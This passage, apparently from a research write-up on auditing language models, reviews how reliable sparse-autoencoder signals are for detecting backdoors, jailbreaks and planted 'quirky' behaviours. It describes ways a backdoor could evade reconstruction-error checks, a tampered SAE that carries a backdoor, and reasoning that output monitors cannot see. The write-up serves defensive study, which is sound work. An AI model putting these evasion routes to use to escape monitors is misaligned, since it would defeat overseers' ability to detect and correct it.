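M is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. The second term gives more weight to rare features. A feature active on one example in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, while one active on one in 10 has a weight of 2.2.

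One experiment used a small model trained on children's stories without typos, then added typos to the text. With typos in half of the words, the average score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of normal text. Since the score doesn't reliably reveal that many typos, it seems unlikely to reveal a single trigger word.

Suresh and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, on Llama 3.1 8B. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 out of 100 features chosen for their correlation with jailbreak success, and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Some difference was inevitable because the features were chosen for that correlation. This signal was in the sparse features, so it isn't evidence about the reconstruction error.

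Other researchers have built SAE-based alarms that don't use the error. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare an image's features with the average features of its predicted class. On a vision transformer, the method detected unfamiliar kinds of images with an average AUROC of 0.924, against 0.894 for the best of seven other methods.

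Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) study a case closer to hidden behaviour in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They then trained detectors only on easy, correct examples and tested whether the detectors could flag faulty answers to harder questions. The detectors used many kinds of internal signal, including SAE features but not reconstruction error. Some did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version with only two names, apparently because the detectors could recognise the name itself. A high score on a planted behaviour can therefore mean that the detector recognises the name in the prompt rather than the faulty computation.

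A small reconstruction error is also weak evidence of safety. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) finds that ordinary, non-sparse autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies so well that they go completely undetected, even far outside the range of the training data. An SAE could do the same. If a feature reads and writes along the same direction, it can reconstruct an activation 100 times larger than normal along that direction with hardly any error. The error would therefore not reveal a backdoor that works by driving a familiar feature to an extreme value.

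An auditor also has to trust the SAE. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered SAE inserted into a model can carry a backdoor while several usual measures of the SAE's quality change little.

### What Anthropic says about relying on such tools

Companies are starting to depend on monitors that read a model's internal activations, though not on the statistical tests above. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components.

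One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

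For auditing the bypass, one advantage of a monitor that reads the full activation is that its input includes whatever the sparse features fail to reconstruct. It could still lose a small or rare signal when it turns the activation into words. The covariance measure and the other residual tests have been used far less in practice on language models than these monitors have, so an auditor has even less reason to rely on those tests alone.
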